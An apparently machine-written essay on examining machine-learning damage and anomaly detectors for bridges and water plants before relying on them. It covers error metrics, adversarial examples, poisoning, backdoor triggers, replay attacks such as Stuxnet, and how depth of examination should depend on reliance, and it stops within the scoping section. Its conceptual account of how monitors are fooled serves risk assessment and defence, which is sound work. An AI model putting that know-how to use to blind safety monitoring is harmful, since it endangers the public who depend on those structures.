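# Examining machine-learning monitoring for security and robustness before its adoption in critical infrastructure

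## How machine-learning monitoring works and how it can be misled

Machine-learning monitoring uses a trained model to judge the condition of a structure, machine or industrial process from sensor readings. The readings might come from accelerometers on a bridge or level gauges in a water plant, and the model's output might be "damaged" or "normal". Engineers call the practice structural health monitoring (SHM) when the sensors are on a structure and the aim is to detect, locate or measure damage.

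Inspectors with ultrasonic probes or ground-penetrating radar can find local damage very precisely, but Zhang and Liang (2025) point out in *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* that such work is slow, expensive and sometimes unsafe on large structures. Sensors are appealing because they stay in place and can record all the time.

Suppose the owner of a road bridge, who sends a crew to inspect it at fixed intervals, has fitted accelerometers and bought a damage-detection model. Because the model runs day and night, the owner would like to send the crew less often. Whether that is a good idea depends partly on how the model uses the deck's vibrations to classify the bridge as undamaged, and on what could make that classification wrong.

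### From vibration to a label

Most sensors cannot measure damage directly. An accelerometer, for example, measures movement, and damage such as a crack has to be inferred from it. Following an older framework for vibration-based damage detection, *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack* (Champneys, Green and colleagues, 2021) divides this inference into four steps: operational evaluation, data acquisition, feature extraction and labelling.

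In operational evaluation, before anyone installs a sensor, engineers decide what will count as damage and what they can afford to measure, and identify the conditions the structure works under. These choices fix the meaning of every later label. For example, many SHM researchers try out their methods on data from a three-storey test frame at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The data set counts the frame as undamaged even when a column has lost 87.5% of its stiffness, because those states stand in for ordinary variation. "Damage" there means a bumper that knocks between two storeys when the frame sways far enough. A model trained on this data learns only that definition.

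Data acquisition is the recording of a structure's vibrations. At Los Alamos, a mechanical shaker drives the base of the frame while accelerometers record the response 320 times a second. On a bridge, the vibrations come from traffic and wind.

The raw recording is long and hard to interpret, so the third step, feature extraction, boils it down to quantities that change when the structure does. A common choice is the frequency response function (FRF). Imagine shaking a structure gently, once a second, then twice a second, then faster, and noting each time how strongly it moves for a given push. The plot of those results against frequency is the FRF:

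H(f) = (size of the response at frequency f) / (size of the input at frequency f)

A random shake contains many frequencies at once, and software separates them afterwards, so they don't have to be tested one at a time. A plot of movement against frequency has peaks at the structure's natural frequencies, where a small push produces a large movement. For a simple mass on a spring, the natural frequency is √(k/m)/(2π), where k is stiffness and m is mass. If damage reduces the stiffness by 10%, the frequency falls by about 5%, so a peak at 2.00 vibrations a second moves to about 1.90. Real bridges have many peaks, and a small crack moves them far less than this. Changes in temperature move them too.

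Damage does not always show up as a shifted peak. On the Los Alamos frame, changes in mass and stiffness mostly moved the natural frequencies, while the knocking bumper showed most clearly at the higher frequencies. Also, nobody measures the force of every lorry that crosses a bridge, so engineers often have to work from the response alone or compare one sensor with another.

In the last step, the model assigns a label based on the features. Champneys and colleagues doubt that a person could spot damage in the raw signals, but a trained engineer can roughly read natural frequencies and damping (how quickly vibrations die away) from an FRF. A person could therefore check for at least gross errors at this stage.

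### Two kinds of model

A classifier can do the labelling step. Its developers collect examples of the structure in known states, label each one, and adjust the model until its answers match the labels. Champneys and colleagues trained a small neural network this way to distinguish 17 states of the Los Alamos frame, then showed that they could make it fail.

The bridge owner cannot easily do the same, because collecting examples would mean deliberately damaging a working bridge. Zhang and Liang note that real structural failures rarely happen in a measurable or repeatable way, so healthy states dominate most SHM data sets. Developers therefore borrow damage examples from simulations, laboratory models or other bridges. Models trained under one set of conditions often perform badly on another structure, and the 68 studies in Zhang and Liang's review are largely attempts to solve this problem.

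The alternative is to train on normal data only and flag whatever departs from it. In a plant, such a model is a process anomaly detector. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared eleven of them on data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a water-treatment testbed whose public recordings cover both normal running and attacks. Several of the eleven work by reconstruction. An autoencoder, for instance, is a neural network that typically compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the readings from those numbers. To do this well it has to pick up how the readings normally go together, such as a tank filling when its inlet pump runs. If the pump runs and the level drops, the rebuilt values come out wrong. The size of the mistake is the reconstruction error:

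e = average over all sensors of (actual reading − rebuilt reading)²

The detector raises an alarm when e exceeds a threshold, and the choice of threshold matters a great deal. Ozbek and colleagues tuned it on a separate set of labelled data that included attacks, then froze it for the final test. So although the detector was trained on "normal data only", it still needed some labelled attacks to set its threshold.

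An owner with no record of damage has to set the threshold from normal data, for example at the level that only 1% of normal readings exceed. With one reading every ten minutes, that threshold produces one or two false alarms a day. The owner cannot tell from normal data how much damage the detector would miss.

Normal-only models have two further weaknesses when used on structures. Zhang and Liang observe that these models usually offer little insight into what is damaged or where. Many existing structures also lack measurements from when they were new. If the owner's bridge already has a crack when the training data begin, the model learns the cracked bridge as normal.

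### Counting the errors

A monitoring model can go wrong in two directions. A missed detection, or false negative, is damage or an attack that the model reports as normal. A false alarm, or false positive, is a normal state that the model reports as damage or an attack. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026), a paper on a compact neural network for water-treatment plants, gives a full set of counts on SWaT data. Each case is a short sequence of readings:

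| | Model raises an alarm | Model stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly present | 13,387 | 108 missed detections |
| Normal operation | 342 false alarms | 16,154 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the model detects, here 13,387 / (13,387 + 108) = 0.992. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 13,387 / (13,387 + 342) = 0.975. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.983 here. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low whenever precision or recall is low.

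These results are very good, but the precision depends on about 45% of the test sequences being anomalous, which would not hold in a working plant. If one sequence in 1,000 were anomalous and the model's error rates stayed the same, 100,000 sequences would include 100 anomalies, of which the model would catch 99. It would also raise false alarms on 2.1% of the 99,900 normal sequences, or about 2,100 times. Precision would fall below 0.05, meaning fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real, while recall would be unchanged. A buyer can therefore learn little from a supplier's precision or F1 figures without knowing how common anomalies were in the test.

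A model's F1 score also doesn't show whether its errors are mostly missed attacks or false alarms. Two of the detectors that Ozbek and colleagues tested on untampered data had nearly equal F1 scores, 0.876 and 0.874, but one missed 14% of the attack readings and the other missed 20%. They therefore report the share of missed attack readings alongside F1.

For a bridge, a missed detection is worse than a false alarm, since the damage can grow until something breaks. But Champneys and colleagues expect false alarms to cost money in needless inspections and to erode confidence in the system until it is useless. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partners in six other countries, adds that alarm errors distract plant operators and can lead them to make mistakes.

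### Accidents and attacks

The errors described so far arise in a model's ordinary operation. Changes in its inputs can make its performance worse, and robustness is how well performance holds up under such changes. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) ties the term to specified changes in the input and an acceptable tolerance. A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies which changes the model is robust to.

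Changes in the data that a monitoring model receives can be accidental, such as sensor noise or slow drift, or deliberate. The two can look identical at the sensor. A gauge stuck at one value may be broken, or someone may be feeding it that value. Random noise pushes readings in no particular direction, and most directions do little harm. An attacker looks for the direction that does the most harm, and can try again after a failure. A model may therefore tolerate a lot of random noise but fail under a much smaller change that an attacker has chosen carefully.

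Researchers also tend to study attacks and accidental faults separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, excludes accidental design flaws from its scope. An owner who tests only for attacks or only for broken sensors leaves the other untested.

Attacks divide by when they happen. An attack on live readings leaves the model alone and changes what goes into it, for instance through a tampered sensor. The usual tool is an adversarial example: an input altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gives a wrong answer. Write M for the model and x for a genuine reading with the correct label y. The attacker wants a second reading x′ such that

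x′ ≈ x, but M(x′) ≠ y

On the bridge, x could be an FRF from a cracked deck that the model correctly labels "damaged". The altered x′ would look the same to an engineer when plotted, but the model would label it "undamaged".

Poisoning is the corruption of training data or labels so that the trained model fails in use. Its effects last until someone retrains the model on clean data. The simplest way to poison a normal-only detector is to slip attack readings into the archive of normal ones, which teaches the model that attacks are normal. The same contamination can happen by accident. Ozbek and colleagues mention missing labels, badly aligned time windows and careless merging of exported files as possible causes.

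A backdoor is a fault planted during training that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present in the input. The trigger might be a faint tone at one frequency on one accelerometer. Without the trigger, the model performs as it should, so it would probably pass a test on ordinary data. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the usual form of this attack requires access to both the training data and the live input, though an attacker who controls the training software can also plant a backdoor.

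### Where such models are in use

In 2020, Champneys and colleagues judged large-scale structural health monitoring (SHM) to be in its infancy, although they cited systems for US Navy hardware and for helicopters. In 2025 and 2026, bridge SHM is still limited to scattered projects. *Smart Bridges Will Solve Our Bridge Crisis*, a conference paper, states flatly that SHM has not gained widespread adoption, but the paper promotes a rival product category, so this claim should be treated with some caution.

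The strongest example of use beyond a single site is in California, where a monitoring platform called BRACE2 started with a plan for five bridges and now covers 22, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Successful Use of Bridge Structural Health Monitoring Systems Relies on Clear Documentation* (2025). It is meant to help officials judge whether a bridge is safe, particularly after an earthquake or an accident. Such a platform need not contain a trained model, since sensors with fixed limits also count as structural health monitoring (SHM). West Virginia's highway agency, WVDOH, has a staged project whose second stage is to cover six bridges of various types and inform decisions about incident response and long-term upkeep.

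The Memorial Bridge between New Hampshire and Maine is closer to a trial, and its operators describe it as a living laboratory. Farjad, Patllola and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Edge Computing Reference Architecture for Data-driven Structural Health Monitoring*, connected its strain gauges to a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The computer reduces each sensor's stream to an average magnitude and sends that to an online dashboard. On 14 October 2024 the dashboard flagged one channel at 512.18 against an expected 426.72. From that reading alone, the 20% excess could be due to a heavy load, a faulty gauge or a real change in the steel.

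Some of the current interest in AI for bridges is in models that don't rely on fixed sensors. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) describes managers turning to AI to predict defects, and its example is a model that the engineering firm Parsons trained on drone photographs and three-dimensional scans.

CISA lists "established and potential" uses in industrial plants without separating the two. Small models inside local controllers can detect anomalies, while others can alert operators to early signs of equipment trouble or predict when machines will need maintenance. The guidance gives no counts of these uses, so it shows little more than that the agencies are familiar with them.

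Owners are interested in monitoring largely for financial reasons. Foden and Zuker (2025) argue that poor information makes owners cautious, and that monitoring lets them skip unnecessary repairs and spend money where it is most needed. They add that the return has been easier to quantify on long-span bridges, which may not help the owner of an ordinary road bridge.

Most of these uses supplement existing checks, so if the model misses something, the owner is roughly where they would have been without it. The plan to inspect less often is different because it treats the absence of an alarm as evidence that the bridge is sound. If the model misses a crack, the owner also skips a visit that might have found it. CISA warns of a related problem in plants, where operators who rely too heavily on AI can overlook safety-critical information that the AI missed and lose the skills they need to run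 the equipment without it.

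## Why security should be examined before adoption, and the objections

The bridge owner's plan to inspect less often only works if the model detects damage when damage is there, including when somebody would prefer that it didn't. Champneys and colleagues think nobody should take this on trust. If owners are to use SHM where lives or large sums are at stake, they hold it to be of the utmost importance that "the security and robustness of the underlying models are rigorously examined". They offer this as an opinion, but the rest of their paper supplies an argument for it, which runs roughly like this:

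1. Owners are starting to use SHM where lives depend on it.
2. The models inside it share weaknesses that researchers have already found in machine learning generally.
3. If a model labels a damaged structure as healthy, the damage can get worse until the structure fails.
4. So someone should examine the models before anyone relies on them in such places.

The paper supports its claim about present use with the examples of OnStar, a navigation and diagnostics service in some cars, the Navy, and helicopter systems. It describes all of these as potential life-safety applications, and therefore as potential targets. That inference is rather hasty, because lives can depend on a system that nobody has any reason to attack, and the paper cites no attack on an SHM system.

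The claim about shared weaknesses has much better support. Researchers first demonstrated adversarial examples on neural networks in 2013, and others later found them in older kinds of classifier (support vector machines, decision trees and logistic regression). A supplier therefore can't escape the problem just by avoiding neural networks. Champneys and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which another group fooled a neural network that detected failures in production machinery, a task closely related to SHM.

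The examination has to come before the model is installed on a bridge, because the owner would learn very little from a few years without alarms. A working model raises no alarm on a sound bridge, but a fooled model also raises none on a cracked one. The owner could find out which of the two it was by inspecting the bridge, but the plan is to have fewer inspections.

Champneys and colleagues also warn that SHM systems are so complicated that a public authority buying one may be unable to tell a good system from a bad one. They want the research community to give authorities guidance against companies that sell substandard or even malicious systems. Requiring sellers to disclose their designs would be one safeguard, but sellers often have commercial reasons to refuse, and an attacker who has the design can work out an attack far more easily. The paper leaves this trade-off open. An owner might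 get most of the benefit by having the seller show the design to an independent examiner in confidence, though the examiner could also leak it.

### What the experiment found

To show the danger was real, Champneys and colleagues built a good damage detector and then defeated it. The recordings from the Los Alamos frame include 50 tests for each of its 17 states. They split each test in half to get 1,700 examples and held back 500 for the final evaluation.

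The classifier was a small neural network with 16 hidden nodes. It identified the exact state in 98.60% of the 500 unseen examples. It missed no damage and raised two false alarms. In the other five errors, it confused damaged states that differed only slightly in the gap at the bumper. A buyer who looked only at these results would have good reason to be satisfied.

A second network was then trained to alter genuine FRFs so that the classifier would mislabel them, while keeping each altered curve close to the original. The wrong labels were chosen to do as much harm as possible, so damaged states were meant to be classified as normal and undamaged states as the most severe damage.

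In the white-box version, where the attacker knows everything about the classifier, the classifier missed 99.58% of the damaged examples (all but one of roughly 240) and raised a false alarm on 100% of the undamaged ones. The same alteration network worked on curves that were not in its training data, so an attacker could run the attack continuously without working out each alteration separately.

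The researchers judged by eye how well the changes were hidden, and did not show the curves to independent engineers. They found the altered curves in the false-alarm cases almost indistinguishable from the originals. In the missed-damage cases, which are the dangerous ones, the altered curves kept their overall shape but differed noticeably in how much they fluctuated.

In the black-box version of the attack, the attacker had some labelled examples and the classifier's answers, but couldn't see its inner workings. The classifier still gave the wrong label in almost every case. However, the altered curves now looked more like the state the attacker was imitating than the true one, and the paper describes them as unlikely to fool a person. Altering one example at a time and picking the best results produced curves that might conceivably fool an observer. The paper acknowledges the cherry-picking,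 but points out that an attacker could do the same, limited mainly by how many times the system lets someone query the classifier.

The black-box curves are less reassuring than they may seem. A person can look at a doctored photograph and see that the label is wrong, but an engineer looking at an FRF cannot see the crack itself. If an attacker makes a cracked deck's curve resemble that of a sound deck, the engineer will probably agree with the model. To catch the change, the engineer needs something to compare the curve with, such as an earlier curve, data from a sensor on a different data path or observations from a visit to the bridge.

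### From a test frame to a real bridge

One objection is that all this happened on a laboratory frame, where the classifier had examples of every state it would have to classify, whereas a road bridge does not provide such a set of examples.

The attack also took place in software, after the computer had turned the vibrations into FRFs. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on models that detect intruders in computer networks, makes a version of this objection for its own field: the features that a model reads are highly correlated and constrained, so an attacker can't set each one freely. The same goes for vibration. An attacker who controls the raw digital recordings could in principle filter them to produce a chosen FRF. Someone who can only shake the deck or tamper with an accelerometer has much less control over what comes out. Champneys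 and colleagues tested neither route. (CEA-List, a French research institute, has demonstrated a physical backdoor, but a backdoor also needs a planted fault in the model.)

There is also little evidence from other machines. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, attacked models that diagnose faults in motor bearings from vibration. He regards an attacker with complete knowledge as unrealistic, so his attacker knew which twelve features the system computed and had similar training data, but didn't know the type of model. The attacker developed alterations using a substitute neural network, then tried them on seven other models, all with F1 scores of at least 0.95 on clean data.

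The results varied widely by model. At the largest alteration he tried, one model fell to an F1 score of 0.52, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) fell from 1.00 to 0.83, and the most resistant model stayed at 0.99. He altered the computed features rather than making the changes at the sensor.

The kinds of error matter more here than the scores. At a somewhat smaller alteration, the random forest classified 498 of 658 healthy samples as faulty, but only three of 3,693 faulty samples as healthy. The attack mostly caused false alarms and mix-ups between faults, so a drop in F1 under attack need not mean that the model has become dangerous. Unlike the attack on the Los Alamos frame, this one wasn't aimed specifically at hiding faults, so the results don't show that hiding them is hard.

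There is even less evidence on bridges themselves. *Human threats and defenses in AI-driven asset management systems* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2025) announced a case study of attacks on a vibration-based bridge monitor, but the abstract contains no results, and the conference lists it as withdrawn after submission.

The laboratory objection therefore shows that the 99.58% figure should not be read as a forecast for a working bridge. It weakens the original argument less, because that argument requires only that a model can be highly accurate on ordinary test data and still fail almost completely under attack. One good example is enough to establish this, and the Los Alamos frame provides it.

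### Would anyone bother?

A harder objection is that such attacks are possible but attackers may not carry them out. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm, and could not find one real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. Much of the research on adversarial examples relies on gradients, which are calculations of which small changes to an input will move the model's answer most.

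They then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the model's output had been uncertain for some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

One economic argument is that attackers choose whichever working method takes the least effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector in as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on what they already knew about phishing.

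Later work hasn't overturned this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and didn't run a new search. On planted faults, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US research programme on tampered models, states that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild, but adds that this doesn't guarantee safety.

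A bridge owner should conclude little from the absence of reported attacks on monitoring models. Phishing detectors face attackers every day, so the lack of gradient attacks there is informative. But few monitoring models are in use on bridges, so there have been few chances to attack them. A successful attack that hid damage would also go unreported, because nothing would appear to be wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

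Machine-learning systems more broadly do get attacked. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about who could reach their data and models. They concluded that researchers often assume attackers can do more than is realistic, such as alter a large part of the training data or send a huge number of queries. But all six attack types they considered, including poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples, were still possible in practice against some of the systems. They also cite earlier reports of both poisoning and evasion outside the laboratory. Their respondents came from AI work in general, so the survey doesn't show how exposed a water plant or a bridge is.

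Attackers have already falsified industrial readings, contrary to the objection that nobody would bother. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, attacked the controllers of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It recorded readings from normal operation and played them back to the monitoring systems while it disturbed the machines, so the plant appeared to operators to be running properly. A process anomaly detector that received only those recordings would have been unlikely to raise an alarm, since the readings were normal.

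Stuxnet was an expensive operation that most analysts attribute to states, and few bridge owners have enemies of that kind. A cheaper attack took place in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, in 2000. A former employee of the contractor that installed the sewage control system used his knowledge of it, a laptop and radio equipment to send his own commands to pumping stations and disable alarms. Large amounts of raw sewage spilled into parks and rivers.

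The two cases are good evidence that some people will make the effort to blind a monitoring system. Neither attacker needed an adversarial example, which fits the view of Apruzzese and colleagues that attackers prefer simple methods.

### The attacker with easier options

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) turns that preference into a general objection. It argues that an attacker who knows everything about a model and can change its inputs has already broken into the system, and probably has simpler ways to do harm. It gives the example of medical scans, where researchers have shown that small alterations can flip a model's cancer diagnosis. Somebody with that much access to the hospital's computers could just edit the patient's record instead.

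Champneys and colleagues consider white-box attacks more realistic for SHM, mainly because of insiders but also because some model designs are published in journals. Raff and colleagues disagree. They consider such attacks impractical for the average company and think an attacker with partial or minimal knowledge is more realistic.

The objection looks right about the insider. The insider on the bridge could change the word "damaged" to "undamaged" before it reaches the owner's screen, or replay vibrations recorded last spring. Champneys and colleagues concede that an attacker with total access could trivially bypass the safeguards.

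But if replaying old data is easier than computing an adversarial example, the owner has to find out who could replay old data and whether anyone would notice. That requires examining the sensors and stored data along with the model. The objection is a reason not to test only with adversarial examples, because a supplier could pass that test with a system that any former employee can switch off.

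In some situations, the easier option is unavailable. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight widely cited attacks on machine-learning systems and found hardened models most useful when an earlier break-in had leaked the data or when the model ran on equipment held by people who could take it apart. An antivirus product met the second condition because anyone could buy a copy and study it. A monitoring model in a cabinet under a bridge may be closer to the antivirus product than to a model on a guarded server.

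### When the model only advises

Perhaps none of this matters much if a person makes the final decision. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that a model is usually one component among several, and that a real attacker has to get past all of them. They give the example of Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. Only a few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom.

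This is a good objection when the monitor supplements existing checks. If a crew inspects the bridge every two years regardless of the model's output, an attacker who suppresses an alarm can hide a crack for at most two years, which is as long as it could have gone unnoticed without the monitor. False alarms could still lead to needless closures, but they wouldn't make the bridge collapse.

If the owner extends the inspection interval to four years because the model has raised no alarms, the same crack can grow for up to four years. The model still formally only advises, but the owner has removed one of the safeguards that made its advice harmless. Human review doesn't replace that safeguard, because a reviewer who receives no alarm has nothing to decide.

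People can also come to rely on a model's advice without anyone deciding that they should. CISA's warning about over-reliance applies here, since a crew whose model has reported "undamaged" for five years may look less closely in the sixth. An owner who claims that the model only advises should be able to name another check that would find damage the model misses, and show that this check doesn't depend on the model.

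### Ordinary faults and the price of protection

Loose cables, drifting sensors and unusual weather will disrupt far more monitoring systems than saboteurs will. The phishing data, though from a different field, support this because most of the pages that confused the detector were merely unfamiliar. An owner with a limited budget could reasonably object that defending against hypothetical attackers takes money away from fixing real faults.

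Raff and colleagues give the objection a mathematical form. Their starting point is that a hardened model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary data, so the owner pays for protection every day and benefits only when an attack comes. Write A for the accuracy of the normal model, z for the accuracy lost by hardening it, and p for the share of readings that an attacker has manipulated. Let cₙ be the cost of an ordinary error and cₐ the cost of an error caused by an attack. They assume that every attack succeeds against the normal model, while the hardened one errs on manipulated readings no more often than on any others. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

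cₐ · p · (A − z) = cₙ · (1 − p) · z

The left side is the loss from attacks that hardening prevents, and the right side is the loss from the extra ordinary errors it causes. If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to pA = z. With a normal accuracy of 95% and 1% of readings manipulated, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. Few owners expect one reading in a hundred to be manipulated, so on these assumptions most should leave the model as it is.

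The answer depends heavily on the relative costs of attack-induced and ordinary errors, which Raff and colleagues accept can differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose an attack-induced error on the bridge costs a thousand times as much as an average ordinary one, because most ordinary errors are false alarms that a technician clears up in an afternoon. Hardening that loses one percentage point of accuracy then breaks even when about one reading in 94,000 is manipulated. At one reading every ten minutes, that is one manipulated reading in roughly 21 months.

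The factor of a thousand is made up, and the formula uses a steady rate of attacks, when a bridge is more likely to go decades without one and then face a determined attack. Still, the calculation shows that the rarity of attacks isn't enough reason to dismiss the risk until someone has estimated the consequences.

They also warn that training a hardened model can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing. The increase is a serious burden for a large image model but hardly matters for a network with 16 hidden nodes.

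A second sensor also protects less well against attacks than against faults. If two independent sensors each fail unnoticed 1% of the time, both fail at once only 0.01% of the time, so the second sensor protects very well against accidents. But someone who can reach the computer that both sensors report to can falsify both readings at once, and can choose to do so in the week when a crack is growing. A safety margin calculated from the frequency of ordinary faults doesn't apply to that case.

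Ordinary faults are still just as important. An owner who can run only one kind of test should probably start with them, because they are certain to happen. But the formula is for deciding whether to harden a model, and an owner can examine a model without hardening it. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's predictions even when no one is worried about attacks.

### What waiting costs

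The last objection is that a long examination keeps a useful tool off the bridge. If monitoring would have found a crack this year, a year of security testing could do more harm than the attack it was meant to prevent. The testing would also delay the savings that Foden and Zuker expect from monitoring.

The bridge owner can avoid most of this loss by putting the model into service while the inspection crew keeps to its old timetable. The owner then has an extra chance of catching damage early and, until the examination is finished, gives up only the savings from cancelled visits. The inspection results can also be used to check the model.

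Delay does more harm where there is no other inspection. A small authority may own a bridge that nobody has inspected for years, or a plant may have equipment that people can't safely reach. A model that nobody has examined for security could still be better than nothing, provided that the owner doesn't take a lack of alerts as proof that all is well. An absolute rule against unexamined models would leave such places worse off.

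### Examination in proportion to reliance

Given these objections, not every monitoring system should have to pass the same full security examination before use. A dashboard that displays strain readings to researchers, as on the Memorial Bridge, doesn't need to withstand a skilled attacker when nobody changes an inspection because of it. Such a requirement would take money and specialists away from structures that need them more.

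Champneys and colleagues ask for examination only where the use is critical to life safety or the economy, and that narrower claim withstands the objection. The condition needs a small adjustment, because a bridge is always critical to life but a particular model used on it may not be. The depth of the examination should depend on how much the owner relies on the model, meaning which other safeguards the owner removes or relaxes because of it and what would happen if it were wrong at the worst moment.

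Raff and colleagues are sceptical of hardening but reach a similar conclusion. They advise most companies against hardened models, but make exceptions for governments, for targets that would reward an attacker highly, and for firms that supply models to others. They recommend that these organisations assess the risk to every model in use, then harden the ones at highest risk and change the surrounding process. Public authorities own most road bridges, and the companies that sell them monitoring systems supply government, so even under this advice the bridge owner should examine the model.

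So while the crew still comes every two years, the owner only needs to check that the model works on ordinary data, that its sensors are sound and that outsiders can't easily get into it. Before extending the interval to four years, the owner also needs evidence about deliberate interference, including both simple and clever attacks.

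## Setting the scope: what depends on the model and who could attack it

The examination starts with a sentence stating what somebody will do differently because of the model's output. The owner can write it before looking at any model. For the road bridge, it might read, "If the model has reported 'undamaged' for the past two years, the crew skips this visit and comes to the next one, two years later." "Monitor the condition of the bridge" is not enough, because nobody acts differently as a result.

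Writing the sentence down reveals problems that a product brochure won't. A crew on the bridge would also check the bearings, the drainage, rust and loose concrete, and accelerometers on the deck respond to few of these, so an owner who cancels the visit loses checks that the model doesn't replace. The sentence also leaves unclear whether the model has "reported undamaged" if an accelerometer was dead for three weeks of those two years. That is much easier to settle now than when a visit is due and money is short.

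### Four degrees of reliance

A monitoring model has the least influence when it only provides extra information. Engineers see its output, but the crew still inspects the same things on the same dates.

A second use is to decide the order of inspections. Suppose an authority has 40 bridges and a crew that can visit 20 a year, and it sends the crew first to the bridges with the most worrying output. Every bridge still gets a visit in each two-year round, but a bridge that comes first in one round and last in the next waits almost four years between visits, although nobody has lengthened the interval. If new alarms at other bridges can keep pushing back a bridge that has none, it may never be inspected, even though nobody decided to cancel its inspection. Ordering is a light use of the model only if each bridge has a latest inspection date that the model's output can't change.

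The third use is to replace inspections, and the bridge owner's plan belongs here.

The last is automatic closure or shutdown, where the output lowers a barrier or stops a pump with no person in between. False alarms are the main worry here, because closing a bridge forces ambulances to detour. The classifier that Champneys and colleagues built for the Los Alamos test frame raised two false alarms on roughly 260 undamaged examples. On a bridge that takes a reading every ten minutes, the same rate would close the road about once a day. The owner could require several alarms in a row before the barrier comes down, but that rule would then need testing, because a hot afternoon could produce several false alarms in a row.

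Automatic closure creates a different risk from replacing inspections, because anyone who wants the bridge shut can now try to shut it by causing a false alarm. If the crew still comes every two years, a missed detection does no more harm than it would with a model that only supplies extra information. An owner who uses one model both to skip visits and to close the road should grade the two uses separately, since the first does harm when the model misses damage and the second when it raises a false alarm.

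### How rare a missed detection has to be

The grade shows which error matters, but not how rare that error must be. Engineers in the process industry use the safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4, to limit how often a safety function may fail. For a function that is needed only occasionally, the limit applies to the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function doesn't act when needed. For a damage detector, a "demand" is the appearance of damage serious enough to report, and a failure is a missed detection.

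| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Damage cases, with no misses, needed to support the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | about 30,000 |

The scale also comes with rules on design and maintenance, so passing a test isn't enough for a model to qualify for a SIL. But the bands are useful for judging what a test result can support.

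The last column comes from a short calculation. Let p be the true probability that the model misses a case of damage, and suppose it misses none in n independent cases. The chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a clean result is very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So the 95% upper bound is

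p ≈ 3/n

The Los Alamos classifier missed no damage in its final test, which included about 240 damage cases (a number inferred from the reported miss rate under attack). The upper bound on its miss rate is therefore 3/240, or 1.25%, so it could still miss one case of damage in 80. That rate falls in the SIL 1 band, just short of SIL 2. One miss in the test would have raised the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7 and the bound to about 2%. The researchers would have needed about 3,000 damage cases without a miss to lower the bound to 0.1%.

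If a serious crack started on such a bridge once in 50 years (a made-up figure), a model that missed 1.25% of these cracks would miss one about every 4,000 years, which few owners would object to. But this calculation requires 240 cases that are independent and resemble the damage on the owner's bridge, and the cases in the Los Alamos test meet neither condition.

One problem is that the researchers cut the recordings in half to get more examples. If they then picked the 500 test examples at random, about seven in ten had their other half in the data used to develop the classifier. Another is that the 8 damaged states, out of 17 states in total, are all versions of one fault on one frame. The same bumper was set at five different gaps, and extra mass was added in three of the states. A classifier that has learned to recognise one rattling bumper will tend to get either all the examples right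 or a whole group wrong.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this kind of grouping. If the cases come in groups of m, and ρ (between 0 and 1) measures how strongly results within a group go together, the effective number of cases is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 240 cases form 8 groups of 30 with a mild correlation of ρ = 0.1 within each group, the effective number of cases falls to about 62 and the bound rises to 4.9%. If all the cases in a group always have the same outcome, the effective number is only 8 and the bound is about 31% (from the exact formula, because 3/n is too crude for such a small n). Nobody has measured ρ for this test, so the bound could lie anywhere in a very wide range.

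The same mistake is easy to make on a working bridge. One crack produces 144 readings a day, or over 4,000 a month, and a supplier could present these as thousands of successful detections. They count as one case when calculating the bound. Repeated readings give the model more chances to raise an alarm, but if it misses the crack on Monday because the crack barely affects the features it uses, it will probably miss it on Tuesday too. An owner should ask how many different instances of damage the test covered, and on how many structures. If none of the damage was a seized bearing, n is zero for seized bearings, however many other instances were tested.

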